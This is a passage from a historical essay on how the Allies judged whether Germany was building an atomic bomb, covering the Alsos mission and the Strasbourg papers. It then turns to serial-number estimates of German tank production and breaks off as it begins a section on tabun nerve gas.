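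He also had reason to doubt that the odds were that long. Almost all the British evidence was a failure to find something, and the search might have missed a small plant of an unexpected kind. The captured ore, by contrast, was known to exist, and nobody knew where it was. A few months earlier, he had seen a confident British estimate of how long the damage at Vemork would last turn out to be nearly five times too long. The British did not claim to be certain either. Frank said they could never "swear with absolute positive proof" that there was no German bomb, and Njølstad and colleagues quote an analysis from as late as November 1944 that found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the urgency and purpose of the German work.

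This justifies the detectors, but it is a much weaker reason for believing in a race, because neither of Groves's two points distinguished a bomb program from the research that the British thought was going on. Germany had the ore because it had overrun Belgium, and would have had it whether or not it was building a bomb. The scientists' early interest dated from 1939 to 1941, and no later discovery could change that. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb, even a very late one, could justify nearly anything. Of Groves's two conditions, only the one about raw material could ever be met, and that required someone to go into German-held territory and find the uranium.

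## The American search and the Alsos mission, 1943 to 1945

When Groves wrote to Dill in January 1944, he already had a team in southern Italy trying to find out what German physicists had done. He had taken charge of atomic intelligence the previous September because no existing service could do the job. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project was so secret that nobody could tell military intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so they could not judge German progress. General Marshall suggested giving the project its own intelligence operation. This got around the secrecy, but it also meant that Groves was both building the American bomb and supplying the estimate of German progress that justified the hurry.

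### Groves's office and Calvert's lists

Groves kept the operation small. John Lansdale, a lawyer, ran security and intelligence. Furman, a civil engineer who had helped Groves build the Pentagon, ran the search abroad under Lansdale. He had Oppenheimer's list of things to look for, and he collected advice from other physicists. They told him to read German journals in electronics and chemical engineering as well as physics, and to look for ties between scientists and industrial engineers. He also asked government agencies for reports of earthquakes, presumably because a test explosion might look like one.

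The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, asked Allen Dulles, its representative in Switzerland, to locate thirty German scientists and three Italians. His best source was Paul Scherrer, a Zurich physicist and an old friend of Heisenberg. In the spring of 1944 Scherrer reported that air raids had wrecked several institutes and that the Germans were preparing new quarters for their physicists in the countryside near Hechingen, in the southwest. The report was correct, but the move was consistent with either hiding a bomb laboratory or protecting the physicists from air raids.

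In January 1944 Groves sent Major Horace Calvert, an oil-industry lawyer, to London. Calvert's team at first treated Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck and Weizsäcker as unaccounted for, although the British had been tracking Heisenberg without much trouble. By studying journals and newspapers and questioning refugees, the team found recent addresses for most of the scientists it was looking for.

Calvert's team estimated how much uranium the Germans were mining at Joachimsthal, in occupied Czechoslovakia, by measuring the ore heaps on aerial photographs taken on different days. To illustrate with invented figures, if a heap grew by 500 cubic meters in a month, and the ore weighed 1.6 tonnes per cubic meter and was 0.5% uranium, the mine would be producing about 4 tonnes of uranium a month. At that rate, it would need about two years to supply a reactor like the 100-tonne one at Oak Ridge. As Bush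 had noticed in 1942, though, Germany also had the Belgian ore, so low activity at the mine proved little.

The team also listed every precious-metal refinery, physics laboratory, uranium handler, pump manufacturer and power plant it knew of in Axis territory, and crossed one off only after showing that it had no part in atomic work. This was far better than Bush's search by electricity supply, because the team could detect a real plant in many ways. Treating every site as suspect until cleared suited a list of places to inspect, but it would have been a poor way to estimate how likely a German bomb was.

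### What Bohr reported

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been Heisenberg's mentor, reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about a visit Heisenberg had paid him in Copenhagen in September 1941. Historians have no full record of what Bohr told Furman. In a letter to Heisenberg, drafted after 1957 but never sent, Bohr wrote that the visit had left him with the firm impression that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". He recalled Heisenberg saying that there was no need to discuss details, since he had spent two years on little else. Bohr's son Aage remembered his father concluding that the German authorities attached great military importance to atomic energy.

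Heisenberg told the writer Robert Jungk a very different story in the 1950s. He said that because a bomb was so difficult to make, physicists had a chance to persuade their governments that none would be ready during the war, and that he had gone to Copenhagen with that in mind. Historians still argue about the conversation, but Furman had only Bohr's side of it.

If Bohr told Furman what he later wrote, his was the best-placed testimony the Americans had, because he was a great physicist who had heard the leading German theorist in person. But it was more than two years old. Heisenberg had spoken to him in September 1941, three months before the German army decided to give up the project, and Bohr could not have known about that decision. Even a perfect account of the conversation would have supported only what Groves already took for granted, that German scientists had been interested early.

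### The fear of a shortcut

By 1944 the Americans knew from their own plants how big a bomb program had to be, and nobody had found a program of that size in Germany. Groves still worried that the Germans had found an easier way. He thought their best chance was plutonium, which needed less industry than separating uranium, especially if they ignored safety. Given how the regime treated the Jews, he expected that it would not hesitate to make them work in dangerous radiation.

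He was probably right about the regime. Leaving out the shielding would have saved concrete and time, but making the plutonium for one bomb would still have released about 8,000 megawatt-days of heat, and a river would have had to carry most of it away. A reckless plutonium program would have been easier to detect downstream than a careful one. Oppenheimer's hypothetical German with a kitchen sink was harder to rule out, because he was assumed to leave no traces.

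The Allies had also learned a good deal about German rockets, partly because people could watch the test flights, but very little about German uranium work. The Americans took the contrast as a sign that the Germans were guarding their uranium work even more closely. Frank, in London, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of information.

The estimate is very hard to refute if Germany might be using a shortcut. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 percent chance that Germany has a program on the American pattern, a 10 percent chance that it has one using some shortcut, and a 50 percent chance that it has no program. Each search has a 90 percent chance of finding the first kind of program if it exists, but only a 10 percent chance of finding the second.

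| | Before searching | After one empty search | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the American pattern | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Program using a shortcut | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| No program | 50% | 79% | 85% |

Empty searches reduce the probability of the program the analyst mainly feared almost to zero, while the probability of a shortcut rises slightly and then barely changes. Even after ten empty searches, it would be about 7 percent, which is still frightening for a weapon this destructive. By then, nearly all the remaining fear would be of something the searches were never likely to find.

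Two other kinds of evidence could reduce it. One was American experience, since thousands of capable people had looked for an easier method without finding one. Wellerstein remarks that, as the size of the American program became clear, one had to start imagining the Germans performing miracles. The other was the German physicists' letters to one another, where a shortcut would still turn up even if it couldn't be seen from the air.

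### Italy and Paris

Lansdale had proposed in mid-1943 that scientists should follow the armies and read those letters. The mission was called Alsos, the Greek for "grove". Groves thought the name was a security risk but kept it because he thought changing it would attract more attention. Boris Pash, an army security officer who had been investigating Communists at Berkeley, commanded the mission. To disguise its purpose, the mission collected information on every kind of military research. Of the four scientists on the first trip, only James Fisk of Bell Laboratories knew its real aim.

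The mission reached Naples in December 1943 and learned almost nothing about uranium. Fisk assessed his sources carefully in his report. An exiled Belgian physicist in Algiers thought the Germans weren't working on a bomb, but Fisk noted that the physicist had no evidence either way and had already decided such weapons were impossible. A second professor there seemed to be a separate source, but Fisk concluded that he was probably repeating the first. In Naples, a physicist said that Edoardo Amaldi had told him in June 1943 that the Germans had tried a nuclear explosive and failed.

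Amaldi was in Rome, which the Allies didn't capture until June 1944. When Pash and Moe Berg, an OSS agent, reached him there, he had no direct knowledge of German progress. But his colleague Gian Carlo Wick had a letter that Heisenberg had written in January, saying that his laboratory had moved to a wooded region in southern Germany, which matched Scherrer's information.

Pash entered Paris on 25 August behind the first French tanks and found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist, in his laboratory. Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress. Goudsmit, who by then led the mission's scientists, judged that Joliot-Curie knew nothing of what was going on in Germany. But he could say who had used his laboratory, including Schumann, Diebner and Bothe. They had considered taking his cyclotron to Germany but decided to use it in Paris.

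Groves took the Germans' use of the Paris laboratory as positive evidence of a German program, since they would not otherwise have needed it. He was right that there was a research project, but he could also have seen this as a sign that the project was small. The United States had about twenty cyclotrons, and a government rushing to build a bomb would probably not have had its physicists share one in occupied Paris.

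### The ore, the toothpaste and the rivers

In September 1944 Pash reached the Brussels offices of Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Congo. The company's head of uranium told him that before the war German firms had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month. He said their orders had then risen enormously, and more than 1,000 tons had gone to Germany since June 1940. Pash's men recovered 68 tons at the refinery at Oolen, within a few hundred yards of the German lines, and about 40 more at Toulouse. Pash wrote that the Americans used this uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

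Groves had told Dill that he needed the "repeated reports" of German raw material explained away, and Pash had now confirmed them. Germany had enough uranium for several large reactors, but the company's records could not show whether anyone was using it.

Thorium caused another alarm, because a reactor can turn it into a bomb material much as it turns uranium-238 into plutonium. Alsos learned that the German company Auer, which also processed uranium, had seized the thorium stocks of a French firm called Terres-Rares. Pash's men caught an Auer employee named Petersen, who, according to Atlas Obscura, was carrying detailed records of where the thorium had gone. He had recently been to Hechingen, but ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* reports that he said he was visiting his mother, who did live there. Auer had expected the war to end soon and wanted the thorium for toothpaste.

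The seizure and the trip to Hechingen had both happened, and Hechingen did have a secret uranium laboratory. These facts alone would have made quite a convincing case for a German thorium program. Pash and Goudsmit avoided that false conclusion by getting hold of the man and his papers.

Alsos also sampled river water, as Oppenheimer had suggested a year earlier. The writer Priscilla McMillan recalled the physicist Philip Morrison saying that Groves gave him an office next to his own, where Morrison analyzed the samples and concluded that there was no bomb project. Negative samples were good evidence against a large working reactor upstream, including the kind run without regard for safety that Groves had imagined. They provided no evidence about rivers that nobody had sampled, or about a plant separating uranium-235, which would not have made its cooling water radioactive.

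### The Strasbourg papers

The best evidence came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a showcase university with Weizsäcker on its faculty. Pash arrived on 25 November 1944 and at first could not find the physicists. He then bluffed the hospital director into showing him a laboratory that Pash wasn't sure existed, and found several of them there dressed as medical staff. They refused to talk, and Weizsäcker was no longer in the city, but he and the others had left their papers behind.

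Goudsmit reached Strasbourg on 3 December. He and a colleague read the files by candlelight while the Germans shelled the city. Most were ordinary letters between colleagues, with a few indiscretions, and one letterhead gave the address and telephone number of Heisenberg's institute in Hechingen. As late as August 1944, the Germans had only recently begun serious reactor experiments and were still unsure of the design. They had not separated uranium-235 in any useful amount. Goudsmit saw that the government had given the work a high priority, but that it was still on an academic scale, about where the Americans had been in 1940. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in any reasonable time", as HistoryNet quotes him. This conclusion is usually dated to November, but given when he arrived, he most likely reached it in the first days of December.

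These papers were much better evidence than anything the Allies had seen before. They were only a few months old, and they came from the people a real program would have needed most. They would also have been very hard to fake, because the Germans would have had to produce years of dull private correspondence and leave it in a city they hadn't expected to lose. The papers made even the shortcut unlikely, since Weizsäcker would almost certainly have heard of it.

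Mott (1948), reviewing Goudsmit's book *Alsos*, called this "certain proof". He also noticed that Goudsmit did not say whether there had been enough evidence earlier to show that a German bomb was most unlikely. By the end of 1943 the British thought there was enough.

### How sure the Americans were

Goudsmit took the news to Bush, who was then in France. Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Bush whether the army should speed up its advance, and accept more casualties, to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another two years if he liked. This was probably the most important use of the Strasbourg papers, because soldiers might otherwise have died because of the mistaken estimate.

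Groves was more cautious. In a letter of 16 March 1945 he called the Strasbourg findings the most complete and dependable information yet, and said they tended to confirm "that the Germans are now behind us". His wording suggests that Germany had a bomb program, but it had none. In his memoirs he went further and wrote of "little probability" of a nuclear surprise.

Historians differ on when Groves stopped worrying. Robert Norris, his biographer, dates it to late November or early December 1944. Wellerstein thinks that Groves wasn't entirely convinced until the spring of 1945, when Alsos held the German materials and scientists, and that Goudsmit also wanted confirmation. The March letter fits Wellerstein's date better, although Groves had reasons to word an official letter carefully.

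Groves's staff also acted as though some doubt remained. On 18 December 1944 Berg carried a pistol in his pocket to Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich on the theory of particle collisions. Furman had told him to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. At a dinner afterwards Heisenberg said that Germany had almost certainly lost the war, and Berg did not try to kill him. Berg had taught himself some physics for the task but could not follow the lecture. Wellerstein doubts that Berg's gut impression alone would have settled anything for Groves. Heisenberg's presence in neutral Switzerland was probably better evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb than anything he said there.

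On 13 March 1945 the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, who was with Alsos, wrote that the Allies might still lose the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time". The letter appears in RIDER Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a collection whose compiler believes that German work went much further than most historians accept. Kuiper didn't say that he meant atomic bombs, and he gave no evidence. At most, his letter shows that not everyone in Alsos shared Goudsmit's confidence.

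### The last finds in Germany

Furman had written before Strasbourg that he would close the atomic side of the mission once it was clear the Germans had made no progress, and Goudsmit told his wife he might be home by Christmas. Instead the mission got more staff and its own equipment. By early 1945 Groves wanted above all to keep German uranium and physicists from the Soviet Union, and from the French because Joliot-Curie was a Communist. On 15 March, at his request, 612 American bombers destroyed the Auer uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which would soon have been in Soviet hands.

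The mission's later findings also confirmed Goudsmit's conclusion. In Heidelberg, Bothe showed him the only working cyclotron in Germany and said the whole project consisted of his own group and 22 other people. Bothe's count was too low because it left out the groups of Harteck and Diebner. At Stadtilm, in Thuringia, Goudsmit found an unfinished reactor pit in the cellar of a school and compared the operation to that of "a rather poor university".

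Alsos found the Belgian ore at Stassfurt in April. About 1,100 tons of it was in sheds above ground, in barrels so rotten that Lansdale's men needed 10,000 new bags to move it. Lansdale wrote that it had "obviously been there a long time". Since 1940 the ore had been one of the strongest reasons for fearing a German bomb, but the Germans had left most of it unused.

Pash took Haigerloch on 23 April, ahead of the French army. British and American scientists measured the reactor in its cave and concluded that it was too small to sustain a chain reaction. The Germans had hidden its uranium under a field and its heavy water in an old mill. Goudsmit retrieved Weizsäcker's papers from a metal drum in a cesspool. On 3 May Pash found Heisenberg at Urfeld, in the Bavarian Alps, with his bags packed.

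### Goudsmit's mistake

Goudsmit correctly concluded that there was no German bomb, but his explanation was wrong. He claimed in articles in 1946 and in *Alsos* (1947) that the Germans had thought a bomb would be a reactor running out of control and had not seriously considered plutonium.

Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* traces the idea that the Germans confused a bomb with a reactor to November 1944, when Alsos heard secondhand that Hahn's institute had estimated that the smallest possible bomb would weigh eight tons. The source had evidently confused the two, but Goudsmit attributed the mistake to the Germans and later misread a letter by Gerlach as confirming it. The Germans had built some of their early reactors as spheres, and Goudsmit printed drawings of them in his book, labeled "Germany's atom bomb".

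In 1948 the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, a friend of Heisenberg's, saw the papers that contradicted Goudsmit in Goudsmit's own office. He wrote to Heisenberg that they supported his account of what the Germans had known. Goudsmit then conceded the point about plutonium, but claimed that the Germans hadn't realized a bomb needs fast neutrons. Heisenberg never worked out the critical mass properly during the war, but that is a much smaller failing than not knowing that a bomb needs fast neutrons.

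Walker thinks the error came from how Goudsmit framed the question. The Americans had shown that a bomb was feasible, so Goudsmit thought the Germans should have known it too. If they had decided against building one, he reasoned, they must have made a mistake in the physics, and he searched until he found one. He also had strong feelings about the men he was judging, since the Nazis had murdered both his parents at Auschwitz.

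Goudsmit's reasoning was another form of mirror-imaging. Urey had assumed that a competent Germany would build what the Americans were building, and Goudsmit, knowing that Germany hadn't built it, concluded that Germany wasn't competent. Neither gave much weight to the possibility that officials who had been correctly told what a bomb could do might still decide to spend the money on something else.

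### The end of the race in Washington

Officials in Washington had begun to speak of the race in the past tense before Alsos found anything important. Stimson told congressmen in February 1944 that they were probably in a race, but in June he told some of the same men that "we had been in a serious race with Germany". Bush, whose note of the meeting is dated 10 June, said they were probably now well ahead because of the heavy bombing of German industry. Berg cabled his findings from Rome two days later. The British assessment had already reached Washington, but Bush cited damage to a German program rather than doubts that one had existed. Wellerstein points out that officials were now using the German threat to justify what they had already spent.

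The project continued because its purpose had also been changing. Bush had discussed Japan as a target with Roosevelt in 1943, and by the end of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have understood that the bomb would not be used on Germany. Wellerstein describes a gradual change with no clear moment of decision. He also sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready in early 1945. If so, Germany escaped atomic attack because the bomb wasn't ready, and the lack of a German bomb program had little to do with it.

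### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left. He had joined to make sure that Hitler could not use a bomb without fear of retaliation. Soon after arriving in early 1944, he realized from the size of the American effort that Germany could not match it. He stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*). Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British group, told him that the Germans had given up, and Rotblat asked to go home.

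According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Department of Energy account, Chadwick told Rotblat in November that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but Goudsmit didn't read the Strasbourg papers until December. Either the month is slightly off, or Chadwick was passing on what British intelligence had believed for a year.

Rotblat gives a further reason for leaving in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article. He was shocked when Groves remarked, at dinner with the Chadwicks in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. But he stayed another eight months, so the news about Germany probably mattered more.

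His biographer Andrew Brown thinks that he was also pushed to leave. Wellerstein (2012) summarizes the argument in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was angry that French scientists in the Allied project were going home to Joliot-Curie, and Chadwick wanted to calm him by removing everyone who wasn't British from the British group. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and his wife was still in Poland. Rotblat himself warned readers that his account left out personal matters that were not unimportant. His stated reason may still be true, but these other pressures make him a weaker example of how a scientist would respond to the news about Germany alone.

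### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues, then and later, why they had not left too. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide.

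Some scientists may also have stayed because they didn't know how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. Norris believes that Groves tried to limit that news to keep people working. The head of security at Los Alamos, who had a thick and largely invented file on Rotblat as a Soviet spy, made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife. So Rotblat, the only scientist who left because of the news about Germany, could not explain his decision to colleagues who had joined because of Germany.

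Szilard had helped start the project in 1939 and had passed on the rumor of a German chain reaction in 1942, but by 1945 he was trying to stop the use of the bomb. In July he and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had justified the work, and that Germany's defeat had ended that danger. They did not think the United States could justify using the bomb on Japan, at least until it had published its peace terms and Japan had refused to surrender. Wellerstein argues that Szilard had changed his mind less than it seems, because his aim had stayed the same while the project's had changed.

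Truman did not see Szilard's petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Meanwhile, Groves was looking for a way to get rid of Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter he sent Cherwell that day, asking about a meeting that Szilard had requested with Cherwell in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had mentioned anything secret at the meeting, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

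## Which wartime sources were right and which raised the alarm

Szilard's rumor of a German chain reaction was worthless as evidence about German research, while the letters that Alsos found in Strasbourg were nearly conclusive. The table ranks these and six other kinds of evidence from most to least reliable, based on how well each matched what Germany was doing.

| Source | What it suggested | What was true | Why it did well or badly |
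|---|---|---|---|
| Captured documents and sites | Germany had no bomb and had barely begun serious reactor experiments | The same | The physicists wrote the papers for one another, and a real program would have shown up in them |
| Scientists' movements | Most physicists were at their usual posts | Many did some uranium research, but Germany had no large program | A crash program would have emptied the physics departments |
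| Journals | Germany no longer thought its fission research worth hiding | The army had decided to give up the project a few months earlier | Anyone could read them, though many American analysts suspected deception |
| An insider's reports | Germany would not go ahead with a bomb | The same | Rosbaud knew the physicists and understood their work, but London had to take his word |
| Raw-material seizures | Germany had what it needed for a bomb program | It left most of the ore unused and sent the heavy water to research groups | The seizures happened, but they fitted a small reactor project equally well |
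| The reputation of scientists | Germany could build a bomb quickly | The physicists were excellent, but none of them proposed a crash program | Reputation is evidence of ability, and officials controlled the money |
| Expert schedules based on the American program | German bombs in 1943 | Germany had no bomb program | The authors subtracted a guessed head start from American plans |
| Second-hand rumors | A German chain reaction by 1941 | Germany never achieved one | Nobody knew who had started the story, and nobody could check it |

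The middle of this ranking is debatable. Rosbaud might deserve second place, since he apparently reported the decision, while analysts could only infer it from the journals and lecture lists. He ranks lower because historians can't see what he sent, and because an agency with only one good informant can't easily tell that he is reliable.

### What the better sources had in common

The Strasbourg letters came from people who were doing the research or working beside those who were, whereas the story of the chain reaction had passed through at least three people by the time Compton read it. A qualification can be lost at each step. For example, neutrons in a reactor experiment can multiply without sustaining a chain reaction, so leaving out one clause can make a modest laboratory result sound like a working reactor. People without scientific training are especially likely to leave it out, which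 is why Goudsmit, whom Houghton quotes, thought the technical details in ordinary agents' reports were "hopelessly nonsensical."

A long chain of sources distorts simple facts less than complicated ones. In 1942 Bethe and Weisskopf heard through Wolfgang Pauli in Princeton that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich. Pauli had heard it from the physicist Gregor Wentzel in Zurich, who had heard it from two visitors who had studied under Heisenberg. That chain was about as long as the one behind the rumor, but a place and a month are hard to garble, and a Zurich physicist could easily find out who was coming to lecture there.

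Several reports with one origin are little better evidence than a single report. Compton, Urey and Wigner agreed on 1943 because they shared a starting point, while the lecture lists and the journals supported the same conclusion for separate reasons.

A source is also useful only if a German bomb program would have changed it. That was true of the lecture lists and the Strasbourg letters, but Compton's date, Heisenberg's reputation and the captured ore would have been the same either way.

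Evidence about capability is still useful for ruling a program out. The Americans made almost no effort to find a Japanese bomb program. According to Houghton, they thought Japan lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough atomic scientists, though they respected the ones it had, and they had seen no sign of interest. They were right, as Japan never came close to a bomb. Their inference was also sounder than the one about Germany, because a country can't build a bomb without uranium, while having uranium doesn't show that it plans to build one.

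The last difference is whether the source had a stake in the answer. Compton and Groves both had a stake in the American program. That doesn't make them wrong, but someone else should have checked their estimates of Germany. If Rosbaud had a stake, it gave him more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down, because he opposed the Nazis and wanted the Allies to win. Houtermans may have exaggerated it when he told the Americans to hurry. A reassuring report from someone in Rosbaud's position therefore deserves extra weight.

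The interrogations at Strasbourg show how hard it is to find a source who is both informed and disinterested. The captured physicists would not talk. The support staff, including Weizsäcker's secretary, were more willing but knew nothing. The letters were better sources than either group because, as Goudsmit noted, "they were not meant to be read by Allied scientists".

Ranking sources by this one case may be unfair, because Germany had no bomb program and any method that tended to find nothing was bound to look good. If the Germans had been running a small, well-hidden program of some unexpected kind, the lecture lists would have been falsely reassuring, and the people who took Compton's side would have looked right. A fairer test needs a question with a numerical answer, which a method could overestimate or underestimate, and German records to check the estimates against. The Allied estimates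 of German tank production come close to meeting these conditions.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the analysts started with tires and went on to tanks, trucks, guns, flying bombs and rockets. German manufacturers numbered almost everything so they could trace faults and supply the right spare parts.

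The simplest version of the method assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to an unknown total N. The Allies capture k of them at random, and the highest number they see is m. There are then m − k lower numbers that they haven't seen, spread over k gaps, one below each captured number. The average gap is (m − k)/k. The unseen stretch above the highest number is probably about as long as the other gaps, so the best guess is to add one more:

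N ≈ m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If the Allies capture four tanks and the highest serial number is 60, the 56 unseen numbers below it fall into four gaps, with an average of 14 per gap. The estimated total is 60 + 14 = 74 tanks. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) calls this formula the best linear unbiased estimator. Unbiased means that its errors average out to zero over many samples, and best means that no other linear unbiased formula has a smaller typical error.

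The typical error is roughly N/k. With four tanks that is about 15 either way, and with forty it would be under 3 percent of the total. Even four tanks are enough to rule out a wild overestimate. If Germany had built 1,000, the chance that four tanks captured at random would all have numbers of 60 or below is about 1 in 85,000. An analyst who believed the figure of 1,000 would have to give it up or explain why the sample wasn't random. No one had a comparable way to check Urey's schedule.

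According to Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, the Allies used precisely this method. In its worked example, fifteen captured numbers with a maximum of 242 give an estimate of 257, against a true figure of 271. According to Ruggles and Brodie, however, nobody could apply the formula directly to German tank chassis, because a central authority had given each manufacturer separate bands of numbers, and the manufacturers didn't use every number. When a factory changed models, it skipped to the next block of 100, leaving part of the old block unused.

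The analysts measured the empty part from the last two digits of about 1,200 chassis numbers, many from captured log books, repair records and parts lists. If the factories had filled every block, about a quarter of the numbers would have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II, a light tank, 42 percent fell in the lowest quarter and 10 percent in the highest. The analysts reduced their totals to allow for this and then checked them against a separate estimate from engine numbers. Gearbox numbers later proved much easier to use, because those for each type of tank ran in only one or two unbroken series.

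### The estimates against the German records

After the war the Allies obtained the production statistics of Speer's ministry. Ruggles and Brodie compare these statistics with the serial-number estimates and with the figures that American and British intelligence agencies had agreed on in August 1942.

| Tanks per month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
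| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The conventional estimate was about eight times the actual figure for June 1940 and four and a half times the actual figure for August 1942. The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for the first month, then 10 percent and 4 percent too low. Results were similar for other equipment. The serial-number estimate of German tire production in early 1943 was 175,500 a month. Actual production averaged 186,100 a month that year, while the other estimates ran from 900,000 to 1,200,000.

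The comparison is a little unfair to the conventional analysts, who made their estimates in August 1942, before the Allies had most of the material from North Africa. The serial-number work began the next year and estimated past production. But the accepted figures were still just as high when the first tank report came out. Intelligence agencies then believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in all, while the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

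### Why the conventional estimates ran so high

Some conventional analysts projected German prewar production forward using British or American experience. This was mirror-imaging, much the same mistake as Urey's. Others estimated how many units the German army had, looked up how much equipment each was supposed to have, and calculated factory output from that. This method multiplies several guesses together, so modest errors compound. If the number of armored divisions, the tanks in each, the loss rate and the allowance for reserves are each 50 percent too high, the result will be about five times the true figure.

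Spies and prisoners produced so many contradictory reports that, Ruggles and Brodie recall, an analyst could find support for any output at all from a given factory. Analysts therefore relied on what seemed reasonable, and "intelligence was bent to the preconceptions in our own minds". After the German victories in Poland and France, it seemed reasonable to assume that Germany had an enormous industry turning out tanks. Ruggles and Brodie blame a "myth of German invincibility" that Nazi propagandists had built on those victories.

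The physicists who feared a German bomb had better reason than the tank analysts to think highly of the Germans, since many had studied with the German scientists. But both groups treated a general impression of German strength as evidence about a particular quantity. The tank analysts could have stayed wrong indefinitely, even with more reports, because they used that impression to decide which reports to believe.

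### When the serial numbers raised the estimate

Serial numbers didn't always reassure the Allies. Just before the Normandy landings, army intelligence worried about rumors that Germany was making large numbers of the Panther, a new and powerful tank. The British had two Panthers to examine, one from Sicily and one that the Russians had captured. Each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire carried the number of its mold.

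On one tank, all the tires came from a plant with nine molds, since every mold number from 1 to 9 appeared several times and none was higher. On the other, the highest mold number from one manufacturer was 77, in a sample of about 20. The formula gives 77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1, or about 80 molds, which is what the analysts estimated. They asked British tire makers how much a mold could produce, allowed for replacement tires, and concluded that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The German figure for that month was 276. So the rumors were right, and the Allies learned before the landings that they would meet more Panthers than they had expected.

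Like the conventional analysts, these analysts relied on British experience. This worked well because the number of tires a mold can produce depends on rubber and heat and is much the same in any country. Urey was trying to judge how much effort the German government was putting into separating uranium, which he could not learn from American experience.

### What the method needs

The captured items have to be a fair sample of what the enemy makes. Aircraft tires made up about 15 percent of German tire production but nearly 60 percent of the first sample, because so many came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts noticed this and treated aircraft tires separately from the rest.

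The analysts did worse with assault guns, which are guns mounted on a tank chassis. Collectors in the field neglected these in favor of tanks (one had a reputation for being "Panther-happy", after the German tank), so the analysts had no serial numbers for many types. Because the collectors had not been looking for assault guns, the missing numbers were poor evidence that few were made. The analysts' estimates were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943. Their own figures for the guns without the chassis pointed to the true level of production, but they did not adopt them. Most of the method's large errors were underestimates like this one.

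The numbers also have to belong to a series that covers everything being counted. The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670, when it had made 1,900. The Germans had numbered their early test rockets in a different series, and none of those rockets had landed in England or Belgium. Later estimates, which covered only new production, were off by at most 17 percent, and two were exactly right.

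The worst overestimate came from counting parts, which the analysts did because the numbering of finished V-1 flying bombs was too complicated for their small sample. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 V-1s in June and July 1944, when it had probably made no more than 6,000. The parts existed, but a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly. The estimate didn't fit the rate at which Germany was launching the bombs, and nobody could explain the discrepancy until after the war. Like those who worried about the Belgian ore, the analysts had good evidence of the materials or parts but none of the finished weapon.

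Finally, the method works only if the enemy leaves the numbers readable. From 1940 the Germans replaced the names of tank manufacturers with three-letter codes, but most firms kept their old style of nameplate, and the army inspectors at each plant kept stamping the same personal numbers. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plate and stamped the code in its place. A government trying to defeat the method could have numbered its tanks at random.

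Serial numbers could not have shown whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. Serial-number analysis depends on the enemy having made many copies of something and lost some of them, and a bomb program may produce nothing to capture until it is nearly finished. The closest equivalent was Peierls and Fuchs's list of German physicists, which was short enough for two people to check name by name.

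## Nerve gas, rockets, the Soviet bomb and the missile gap, 1943 to 1961

The Allies greatly overestimated both the German bomb and German tank production, but governments also underestimate their rivals, as they did in some of the most famous mistakes of the next two decades. Both sides misjudged each other's nerve gas programs, one by overestimating and the other by underestimating.

### What Hitler heard about tabun

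In the 1930s the chemical company I. G. Farben developed tabun, a nerve agent that kills within minutes. On 15 May 1943 Otto Ambros, the company's leading expert on chemical weapons, flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia to report on Germany's supplies of poison gas. The main record of the meeting is his own testimony to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which tried the company's directors after the war.

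Ambros recalled telling Hitler, who had asked what the other side was doing, that countries with plenty of ethylene could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler said that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros answered that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad", because a description had appeared in 1902 and related substances were in patents. He said that if Germany used such gases, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

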